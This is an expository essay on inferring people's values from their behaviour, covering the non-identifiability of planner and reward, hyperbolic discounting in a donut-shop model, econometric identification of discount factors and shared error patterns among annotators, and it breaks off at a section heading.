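# Shared patterns of human error as a prior for inferring individual values

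## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

What people do is evidence of what they value, and two fields have developed methods for inferring values from behaviour. Economists estimate what buyers and workers want from the choices they make. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines tasks from human examples, because nobody can write down in full what makes a table clean or a route home pleasant. This method infers the goal behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that achieves a given numerical goal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how closely its mathematics matches models that econometricians developed independently. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips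 to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

These methods mostly assume that people choose well, or nearly well. Often they don't, and then an observer needs some account of their mistakes to infer their values from their behaviour. One proposal is to base that account on the errors people have in common. They share rules of thumb, they are inconsistent from one day to the next, and they look only so far ahead. Knowing how people in general go wrong might then be enough to interpret each individual's behaviour. Behaviour alone settles very little about a person's values, so the inference would depend heavily on this knowledge.

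### Policy, planner and reward function

A commuter drives to work along the river. The trip takes her 35 minutes, and the motorway would take 25. Perhaps she likes the river, or perhaps she wants to arrive early and has never worked out that the motorway is faster.

We can distinguish these readings using three terms. Her reward function, R, assigns a number to how much she values each outcome or action, such as saving a minute or seeing the water. Her planner, p, is the process, including its flaws, that turns those values into behaviour. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every situation. The planner takes in the reward function and produces the policy, so p(R) = π. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces π is called a decomposition of π.

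A policy includes what she would do in fog, when late, or after a friend told her about the motorway, as well as what she did on past trips. Telling her about the motorway and watching what she does therefore only reveals more of her policy. If she still takes the river road afterwards, she may love the river, distrust the friend, or be too set in her ways to change. Asking her has the same limitation, because her answers are also behaviour.

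### Every reward function fits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could conclude from perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour (their complete policy) and environment. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that outputs π no matter which reward function it receives; then p(R) = π.

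They call this result trivial, and the planner in the proof is implausible, since it describes a person whose values have no effect on her conduct. But the theorem shows that consistency with behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Ruling any out requires an assumption about the planner. This is a "no free lunch" result, meaning that without assumptions, data favour no conclusion over any other.

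Not knowing the true reward function can lead to large regret, which is the value a policy loses, measured by some reward function, compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the true reward function, its regret on some reward function is at least half the worst possible. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap, D, between the best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy loses x on R, it loses D − x on −R, where the best and worst policies change places. At least one of these losses is D/2 or more, and the commuter's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R.

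Even an observer who knows the planner exactly faces two milder ambiguities. The first is that rescaling all rewards by a positive factor changes no choice. The second is reward shaping, which adds a quantity that depends on the present state and subtracts its discounted expected value in the next state. Shaping also changes no choice, as Kang (2026) proves for noisy choosers in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Rescaling is harmless, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the person in two sufficiently different environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, up to a constant. Not knowing the planner is a worse problem, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

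Armstrong and Mindermann go on to build three decompositions that fit any policy at all. They call them degenerate.

- The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0). The commuter values nothing and takes the river road regardless.
- The greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did, (p_g, R_π). The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π pays 1 for each thing the policy does and 0 for everything else. On this reading she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.
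- The negation of the greedy pair, (−p_g, −R_π). Here she dislikes every action she takes, and her planner reliably picks the action with the lowest reward.

No one would describe a real driver in any of these ways, but a reversed decomposition is harder to dismiss. Let (p, R) be the planner and reward function in the account a perceptive friend would give. Define a second planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so every sensible account of a person has a counterpart with identical behaviour and exactly opposite values.

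Such a reversal can even look natural in a single decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, and the call fits both. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would distinguish the two explanations in practice, but only if the observer already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Reading the algorithm in her head might also help, if someone could establish which part of it represents "Bob's cards" and which represents "Bob's mood".

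### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists face endless hypotheses that fit their data and usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. The same approach looks promising for inferring values. A planner that ignores all values, or a reward function that lists everything a person does, looks like a contrived explanation that Occam's razor should rule out.

Preferring simpler explanations does not identify the commuter's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. In the shortest program for any decomposition that fits the commuter, running the planner on the reward function yields the commuter's policy, π. A few more lines turn π into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into the reward function R_π with a greedy planner. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small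 constant more complex than the simplest decomposition. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R).

They prove this on the condition that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that it expresses these small operations briefly. A language designed for the purpose could make the sensible decomposition the shortest. They also make a stronger conjecture, that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would select the wrong answer. They argue that a sensible decomposition has to specify how large every bias is in every situation, and has to settle judgements about rationality on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

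The conjecture is the weak part of the argument. The complexity of a sensible decomposition does not show that anything shorter generates the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might well include something like real desires and limitations, in which case every degenerate pair would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe by empty initial conditions plus a law that lists every event, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

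But even if the objection succeeds, it gives only weak support to the friend's account. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of length. If the two minus signs add three bits, the prior makes the friend's account eight times as probable as its exact opposite, which is poor odds for anyone about to act on a person's behalf. Physics doesn't have the same problem, because a physicist who wants only predictions can use either version of a theory, whereas someone who wants to help the commuter needs the reward function itself.

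Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that when complexity includes running time as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still near the minimum, and so are the greedy pairs if planners can read the reward function's program. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair and its negation, because their planners are trivial, and the indifferent pair passes a limit on only the reward function's complexity because its reward is zero. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

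### Where knowledge of the population enters

In terms of probability, the gap has a precise location. To learn about R from π, an observer needs the likelihood, the probability of the policy supposing that the person has that reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners. If planners are deterministic, the first factor is 1 when p turns R into π and 0 otherwise, so the likelihood is the total weight of the planners that turn R into π. Each weight P(p) is the probability of that way of choosing before we observe this person. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the likelihood is undefined without these weights. Giving every conceivable planner equal weight does not help, because the same fraction of planners produces π for each R. All reward functions then receive the same likelihood, so the behaviour provides no evidence about R.

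A population prior uses what is known about people in general to set P(p), and it affects only that term. Suppose the commuter either likes the river or wants to arrive early, that both are equally likely at the outset, and that each driver has one of three planners. The shares of drivers with each planner, given below, are invented.

| Planner | Route if she likes the river | Route if she wants to arrive early | Share in town A | Share in town B |
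|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | River | Motorway | 70% | 30% |
| Repeats the first route she learned (the river) | River | River | 29% | 69% |
| Picks the worst route | Motorway | River | 1% | 1% |

She takes the river road. In town A, the likelihood of that choice is 0.99 if she likes the river and 0.30 if she wants to be early, so the probability that she likes the river is 77 percent. In town B, where habit is common, the likelihood if she wants to be early rises to 0.70, and the probability that she likes the river falls to 59 percent. Her driving is the same in both towns, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed mixture of errors.

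Observing other drivers is not enough to establish the shares, because the theorem applies to those drivers too. If everyone in both towns had the reversed planner and the reversed values, every car would still be on the same road. Assuming that many people share one planner rules out some decompositions, but not this reversal. The 1 percent in the bottom row is therefore partly a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be learned from behaviour alone. Economists who study consumer choice disagree over such assumptions.

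People manage to judge one another's aims and lapses every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. This is the best reason in their paper for optimism about a population prior, since it suggests that there are shared assumptions to write down. But observers can agree and still be wrong. The paper also cites experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

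### What the error model is for

An observer who wanted only to predict the commuter would need only her policy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated what prediction leaves out in what he called the easy goal inference problem. We are given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even under those assumptions.

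Christiano's explanation concerns what an AI system should do differently from the person it serves. A navigation system that acted on a perfectly accurate model of the commuter would send her along the river every morning. To improve on her choices, it must treat some part of her policy as a mistake and discard it, and keep the rest as an expression of what she wants. An error model, an explicit assumption about how her planner departs from the best choice, separates the two. Greater predictive accuracy does not, because both readings of her driving predict it equally well. Christiano therefore considered the error model the central problem, and doubted that a full model of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a full model of human behaviour.

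He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company. One possible reply is that a helper rarely needs to know every human error, only those that affect the decision at hand. This reply makes shared patterns of error attractive, and they come in three broad kinds.

Noise is the easiest to write down. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

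P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including its later consequences, and σ sets the amount of noise. The person always picks the best option in the limit as σ goes to zero, and chooses more randomly as σ grows. If the commuter takes the river road on nine days out of ten, the formula implies that she values it more than the motorway by σ ln 9, or about 2.2σ. Behaviour does carry information about values when the planner is fixed in this way.

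The formula has two derivations, and Kang proves that they give the same behaviour. Econometricians derive it by supposing that the person always picks her best option but feels passing influences that the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers derive it by supposing that she gains something from varying her choices. On the econometric reading, taking the motorway on the tenth day was not an error, because she had a reason that morning. Someone who reads σ as carelessness would call it an error, and no record of her trips could settle which it was.

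A good fit does not support the formula either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is noisily rational under some reward function. Rawat and Rust get a perfect match by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. A single number may also be unable to describe a person's noise. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that using one setting assumes the person is equally rational about every feature of a task, which may be false when attention is limited or some parts of the task are harder. For example, the commuter may be precise about time but careless about fuel.

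Heuristics, the rules of thumb behind many known biases, produce errors that tend in one direction. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. Such errors don't average out over many observations as random noise does. If habit keeps the commuter on the river road, each further trip will count as more evidence that she loves the river under a noisy-rationality model. The model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't include the way she actually chooses. Knowledge of the population ought to help most here, since psychologists have documented many such biases, but they have mostly documented them as averages. A prior over planners also needs answers to two questions Armstrong and Mindermann ask, which are why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and whether anyone can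 measure it in one individual rather than a sample.

Bounded planning means choosing well only as far as foresight or computation allows. If the commuter has never found a chain of twelve side streets that would save her four minutes, her usual route doesn't show that she enjoys traffic. Some cognitive scientists generalise this idea as resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of limited computation, so many apparent biases are sensible ways to save it. In principle, this theory could supply a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. People's limits also change as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning to act well. They establish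 guarantees for some inference methods and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Two standards of success

Whether a population prior works depends on the standard for success. Under the average-case standard, a method succeeds if it correctly infers the values of most people drawn from the population. The worst-case standard requires it to do so for every person.

Christiano holds his own research to something like the stricter standard, though on a different problem, keeping AI systems from deceiving the people who train them. In *My research methodology* he describes alternating between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. If he finds even one, he goes back to work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes a strategy, and a breaker, who constructs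 a case in which it fails. The strategy must work even in very unlikely cases. Christiano's reasons are mostly practical. Finding one failure is quicker than working out how a method usually behaves, toy cases become informative, and a method that survives does not depend on guesses about future technology. He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives at 25 to 50 percent.

If the breaker may use any logically possible person, the breaker can defeat any method that infers values from behaviour alone. The breaker presents two commuters with the same policy, one with the planner and values (p, R) and the other with (−p, −R). The method must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Christiano's version of the game excludes stories that contradict what is known about the world, so the builder can win only by showing that nobody is like the second commuter.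 A population prior would have to rest on that claim about human psychology.

By the average-case standard, a method can ignore the second commuter as long as drivers like her are rare. If one driver in a hundred chooses as she does, the method can still be right about the other ninety-nine, which may be good enough for a navigation service. The errors matter more when a powerful system searches through many possible plans for the one that scores highest on the inferred values, because such a search tends to find the places where the inference is wrong. The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, since a method that cannot represent how the second commuter chooses will keep misreading her however much of her behaviour it observes.

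## Inferring tastes from people who give in to temptation

Many people set out for a healthy lunch and buy a donut on the way. Under noisy rationality, each donut counts as evidence that they like donuts best, just as each habitual trip made the commuter seem fonder of the river. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) instead included temptation in the error model. They assumed hyperbolic discounting, a particular kind of impatience, and estimated its strength together with the person's tastes. They mention a smoker who wishes to quit, but the example they developed was about choosing lunch.

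### A discount curve that reverses choices

To discount a future reward is to give it less weight than the same reward now. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, a person who can have $100 or wait one more day for $110 values the options like this:

| Choice | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 |
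|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

She takes the $100 if offered the choice today, but a month ahead she prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. A k of 1 is unrealistically steep for money, but the same reversal happens for any k above 0.1, since a month ahead she would prefer the $110 whatever k is.

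Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, cannot produce this reversal. It multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, δ, for each day of delay. Choosing today, she would compare 100 with 110δ. Choosing a month ahead, she would multiply both values by δ³⁰, so she would still prefer the same option.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

How someone plans depends on both her discount curve and what she expects her later self to do. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who assume their later selves will weigh the options as they do now, from sophisticated agents, who correctly predict their later choices, including choices they now want to avoid.

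Both types navigate a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes the second donut branch and she goes in there. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts.

To see why, suppose a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 20, with k = 1 and each step of walking counting as one unit of delay. The first donut shop is 4 steps away and the second is 5. The cafe is 7 steps away by the direct route and 8 by the detour. At the start, Alice values the nearer donut at 10/5 = 2 and the cafe at 20/8 = 2.5, so she heads for the cafe by the direct route. When she reaches the door of the second shop, the donut is worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 20/3 = 6.7, so she buys the donut. Beth foresees that she would do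 the same, so she values the direct route at only 10/6 = 1.7, as a donut five steps away. She values the detour at 20/9 = 2.2 and takes it. If the detour took 10 steps, she would value it at 20/11 = 1.8 and go straight to the nearer donut shop instead.

Alice's walk is informative because it is a bad plan whether she prefers the cafe or donuts. A good planner who preferred the cafe would have kept walking, and one who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer shop. Naive temptation explains the walk, but only if she values the cafe at more than 16 (otherwise she would not have set out for it) and less than 30 (otherwise she would have resisted the donut).

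In the formal model, both agents are noisily rational about discounted value:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, d, a))

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, d + 1, a′)]

U is the reward function, and a higher α means less noise. The second line adds the discounted reward from the current action to the value the agent expects from the next state, s′, and her next action, a′. Alice predicts a′ as if the delay were still d + 1, so she expects to stay as patient about lunch as she is now. Beth predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will actually choose. Each restaurant has two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

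### What three lunches reveal

The observer has to work backwards from the walk to the walker. Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five unknowns, θ = (p, U, Y, k, α). Here p stands for her beliefs, such as whether she thinks the noodle shop is open (the previous section used p for the planner), and Y for her type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of the five:

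P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

For P(θ) they used independent uniform distributions over bounded ranges. What they took from psychology was the shape of the curve and the two types of planner. They did not use any figures on how common or how strong the bias is. (Other researchers have tried to learn the error pattern itself from data.)

Two explanations of Alice's walk remain after this calculation. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat better than donuts. Beth's walk has more possible explanations. If the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. Even if she was avoiding temptation, her walk fits several combinations of discount rate and liking for the cafe. If she liked the cafe much more, she could have walked past the donuts safely, unless her discount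 rate was also higher.

Over three lunches, one agent ate at the donut store twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model that included the bias gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent preferred the cafe, while a model without the bias concluded that the agent preferred donuts. The model without the bias had to treat the cafe trip as noise, which also made its predictions of later choices vague.

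Accounting for one bias was therefore enough to reverse the preference that most of the choices suggested, but only by a small margin. If the two restaurants were equally likely to be the favorite beforehand, the odds moved to about 1.4 to 1. The figure also depends on the prior over errors, and it rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability.

### Human judges

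The agent on the map is fictional, so it had no real tastes to check the answer against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with human judges, reasoning that people are practised at reading one another in familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and two earlier episodes had suggested that it liked the cafe best. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and to simply preferring a donut or a long walk. But the earlier episodes had already shown them most of what they needed to know about the agent's tastes. The experiment shows that people recognise temptation when they know what someone prefers, which is easier than working out the preference.

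The second experiment removed that help. Judges saw one route, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the agent knew the area, and wrote their own explanations (31 people for Alice's route, 40 for Beth's). Temptation now ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as not knowing about the closer donut shop, liking the second one better, or being on the way to get noodles. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. Evans and colleagues say temptation ranked lower because it requires a narrow range of values, as the gap between 16 and 30 in the invented numbers above illustrates.

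In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 percent of them thought the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 percent, but the comparison is weak support for the model. The share of people who give an answer is a different quantity from one observer's confidence in it. The paper also reports a 95 percent margin of 7 points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers the margin would be nearer 14, and an even split lies inside both. Still, the judges did not simply count donuts, as a model without the bias more or less does.

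The model's inferences could match those of human judges and still be wrong, because both could contain the same mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard for evaluating the model is a priority for later work.

### How widely people share the pattern

Psychologists call the reversal the common difference effect, or present bias, and have found it with delays of years as well as days. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes people who choose $100 today over $120 in a year, but $120 in two years over $100 in one year. Adding the same delay to both options tends to make people more patient.

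*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) reports the widest test, a survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income now and 10 percent more in a year ($500 or $550 for Americans). The researchers then varied the amounts and delays to look for present bias and four other inconsistencies, including gain–loss asymmetry, in which people discount money they will receive more steeply than money they must pay.

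Discounting appeared in every country, and Ruggeri and colleagues call it "globalizable (though not universal)". On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient), national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20 percent of the variation in these scores and 8 percent in present bias, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

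A population prior built in one country should work tolerably well in another. But only 54 percent of participants showed any of the five inconsistencies. The most common was gain–loss asymmetry, at 40 percent, and present bias was much less common. The test was coarse, with delays of a year or more, so it would have missed people who reverse their choices only when a temptation, such as a donut, is within reach. Even so, the figures support giving some weight to the possibility that a given person is present-biased and then looking at that person, rather than assuming the bias from the start.

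Such a prior could lead an observer to misjudge people in countries with very high inflation. In the survey, they discounted future gains much more steeply but showed present bias less often. An observer who treats a high k as a defect would call them impulsive, even though money promised for next year may buy far less by the time it arrives. People with more savings were generally more patient, except for the very richest.

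The choices were hypothetical, which Ruggeri and colleagues defend by citing evidence that hypothetical choices resemble real ones. They also discarded nearly half of the 25,877 responses, some because people failed an attention check that asked whether they would rather receive a sum now or pay the same sum in a year. Most who failed were presumably not reading, but a filter like this also removes anyone who chooses in a truly strange way.

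### Why choices do not reveal a discount factor

If people differ so much, estimating each person's impatience from her own choices requires further assumptions. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that any discount factor fits the same choices perfectly, given a suitable reward function.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the result to present bias. It approximates the hyperbolic curve by giving a reward t periods away a weight of βδᵗ. Here δ is ordinary patience, and a β below 1 is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow multiplies its weight by βδ, while each further day of delay multiplies it by only δ, which produces the same reversals.

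Their proof works backwards from the last period. No future remains there, so under noisy rationality the analyst can set a reference option's reward to zero and infer the other rewards directly from the choices. Those rewards determine the value of reaching the last period in each possible situation. One period earlier, the log odds of a choice equal its immediate reward plus βδ times a difference in future value that the analyst has already calculated. Subtracting the second term leaves the immediate reward, whatever β and δ the analyst has assumed. Repeating this step back to the first period gives a complete reward function for every pair of β and δ.

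Suppose that someone at the donut shop door goes in 73 percent of the time, so the log odds are 1, and that walking on brings a future benefit worth 4. Then

1 = u − βδ · 4

where u is the immediate pleasure of the donut. An analyst who assumes βδ = 0.25 gets u = 2. The donut is worth half of what she gives up for it, so she is yielding to temptation. An analyst who assumes βδ = 0.9 gets u = 4.6, and she simply prefers the donut. Both fit her behaviour exactly.

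Abbring and Daljord (2018) report in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers often pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. They object that such choices often lack economic justification, since estimates differ a good deal between populations and kinds of decision. For example, a person's patience about savings may be a poor predictor of how patient she is when choosing lunch.

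Even with the correct discount factor, inferring rewards requires another assumption. Kang describes the usual one, that the reward of one action is known in every situation. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Kang considers the assumption a normalisation that rules out no preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value yields wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions under new conditions, even when the model fits the data perfectly.

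### Exclusion restrictions

The alternative to assuming a discount factor is an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that something observable changes what a person can expect in the future without changing her reward from an action today. If her choices respond to it, she must be looking ahead, and the size of the response indicates how much weight she gives the future. In examples that Abbring and Daljord collect from earlier research, news about the quality of future games does not make a console more fun now, and a planned regulation can raise a firm's costs later without affecting them now.

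Abbring and colleagues study margarine purchases. Households tend to stick with the brand they bought last, so today's purchase affects what they will want next week. A rival brand's price does not change how much a household enjoys this one, but it helps to predict next week's prices. The analyst therefore compares weeks in which a brand's own price and the household's last purchase are the same but a rival's price differs. An earlier study of such purchases, which allowed only for ordinary discounting, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Taken literally, this means that a saving four weeks away counts for less than 3 percent of a saving today. The estimate may reflect how little thought people give to margarine more than how they value their future.

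One exclusion restriction is often not enough to identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that it narrows the factor to a finite set of values, which can contain more than one. Identifying present bias requires at least two restrictions and three periods of choices, and even then the separate estimates of β and δ are poor, although the estimate of their product is precise. The two factors have nearly the same effect in the equations, so the data barely distinguish someone with a strong pull towards the present from someone who is evenly impatient. The method also assumes that everyone is sophisticated, like Beth, and doesn't readily extend to people like Alice.

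Hanming Fang and Yang Wang had claimed a more general result in a 2015 study of why women skip mammograms. Their model allowed for people who only partly foresee their own present bias, and they argued that exclusion restrictions identify it "generically", meaning in all but exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, replied that the central proposition was void. Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" was so loose that a model could satisfy it and be identified nowhere, and their proof was incorrect and incomplete. These flaws invalidated the argument but did not show that its conclusion was false, and Abbring and colleagues later wrote that the mammography model may well be identified.

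Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives another method for sophisticated people who face a deadline, proving that the way their choices change over time uniquely determines β, δ and the rewards. This result also requires some restriction on tastes, because the original problem would return if rewards could change freely from one period to the next. Abbring and colleagues make a similar point about an example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which people want one apple today rather than two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day rather than one in a year. Tastes that change over time can explain these choices without any present bias.

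Knowledge of other people can help in inferring a person's tastes. Rawat and Rust cite a result that, by observing several experts who share a reward function but have different planning horizons, one can identify both the rewards and the experts' discount factors. A population prior is meant for the opposite case, in which people plan alike but want different things.

Evans and colleagues could infer the agent's tastes from three lunches because their model assumes that a donut has the same value on every day and by every route, that walking is never a pleasure in itself, and that the discount curve has a known shape. Those assumptions are reasonable for a street map. But the judges in the first experiment could choose the explanation that the agent just liked a long walk, and if that is true, the detour is no longer evidence of temptation.

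Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for reversals more directly, for instance in people who pay to restrict their own later choices. Someone who locks her savings away gets nothing for it today, so she probably does it because she distrusts her later self. Beth's detour is a small example of this. But a reversal shows only that two of a person's choices conflict. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as what the agent really wants, which favors Beth's preference when she sets out over her preference at the shop door. Most people would probably agree with this in the case of donuts, but it is a normative assumption.

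### The person who likes donuts

Suppose that Dev likes donuts better than anything the cafe serves. He has donuts on two days, and on another he takes the long way round to the cafe because the weather is good. Evans and colleagues gave their model this same record, so it would assign a probability of 0.59 to Dev preferring the cafe. A lunch service that acted on this estimate would steer him away from the food he enjoys. A prior from a population in which temptation is common would increase the error, because his donut choices would be even weaker evidence of his taste.

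Observing more lunches might not correct the mistake. Dev will usually walk straight to the nearest donut shop, but so will Beth when the detour is too long, since she knows she would give in anyway. A choice made well in advance would show the difference between their tastes. If both had to order today for a lunch next month and couldn't change the order, Beth would choose the cafe and Dev would still choose the donut. Ordinary records of where people eat seldom include a choice like that.

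## Learning one error pattern shared across tasks or people

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built the form of the bias into their model and estimated its strength from the agent's choices. An observer who doesn't know which biases to include could try to learn the planner instead. She could watch many people, or one person doing many tasks, and assume the planner is the same throughout.

### One planner for a hundred people

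Suppose 100 people each choose between A and B, and 70 choose A and 30 choose B. Each person has a planner, a rule that turns her values into a choice. It either maximises, picking the option she values more, or minimises, picking the one she values less. If planners can differ from person to person, each choice has two possible explanations, so the group's choices have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If all 100 people share one planner, only two explanations remain. Either everyone maximises and 70 people prefer A, or everyone minimises and 30 prefer A.

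If the observer learns from another source that Carol, who chose A, prefers A, that one fact shows that she is a maximiser. Everyone else must then be one too, so the other 99 preferences follow from their choices.

This depends on Carol being like the others. Say that 95 of the 100 maximise and 5 minimise. The observer misreads the 5 minimisers if Carol is a maximiser, and all 95 maximisers if she is a minimiser. If the known person is picked at random, the observer misreads 9.5 people on average, compared with 5 when assuming that everybody maximises. Knowing several people's preferences is safer, because the observer could tell from a disagreement among them that the group has no common planner.

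Assuming a shared error pattern also makes it harder to explain people's choices with Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. A planner that ignores values makes the same choice for everyone in the same situation, so it cannot produce both the 70 and the 30 unless it chooses at random.

### Relabelling everyone's values

The all-minimiser reading is one case of a general problem. Let p be the shared planner and R₁, R₂ and so on the people's reward functions. Take any one-to-one relabelling f, a rule that replaces each reward function with another so that no two become the same. Now define a planner that first undoes the relabelling and then does what p would have done:

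p′(R) = p(f⁻¹(R))

For every person i, p′(f(Rᵢ)) = p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ, so everyone behaves exactly as before but with different values. Each person can have her own relabelling if people have separate planners, but a shared planner requires the same relabelling for everyone. Sharing therefore reduces a hundred free choices to one, though no amount of behaviour can determine which relabelling is correct.

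If more than two reward functions are possible, knowing Carol's is not enough. Suppose people differ only in whether they like A, B or C best. The three reward functions can be relabelled in six ways, and learning that Carol likes A best leaves two, since B and C might still be swapped. The observer also needs a person known to like B best or one known to like C best. With n possible reward functions and no limits on the planner, the observer needs a known person for n − 1 of them. In a realistic task n is enormous, so known cases help only if the planner is also simple enough to extrapolate from them.

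The same ambiguity appears in data from real people. Companies train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and the judges may favour, say, longer answers whatever their quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a personal bias θₖ towards such an attribute. When only the first answer is long, the log odds that annotator k picks it are

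r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θₖ

where r is the quality that all annotators are trying to judge. Suppose that Ann's log odds are 1.5 and Ben's are 0.5. Ann's bias is then greater than Ben's by 1. But the long answer may be no better than the short one, with biases of 1.5 and 0.5, or it may be better by 1, with biases of 0.5 and −0.5. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes fix every difference between annotators' biases, provided that a chain of shared comparisons links them, and leave the common level open.

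By default, their method treats a taste that all the annotators share as bias. With 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that a standard training method caused. If the annotators liked long answers because they were more complete, the method has discarded something they valued. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of where to set the common level "a normative decision".

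### Simulated walkers on 14-by-14 maps

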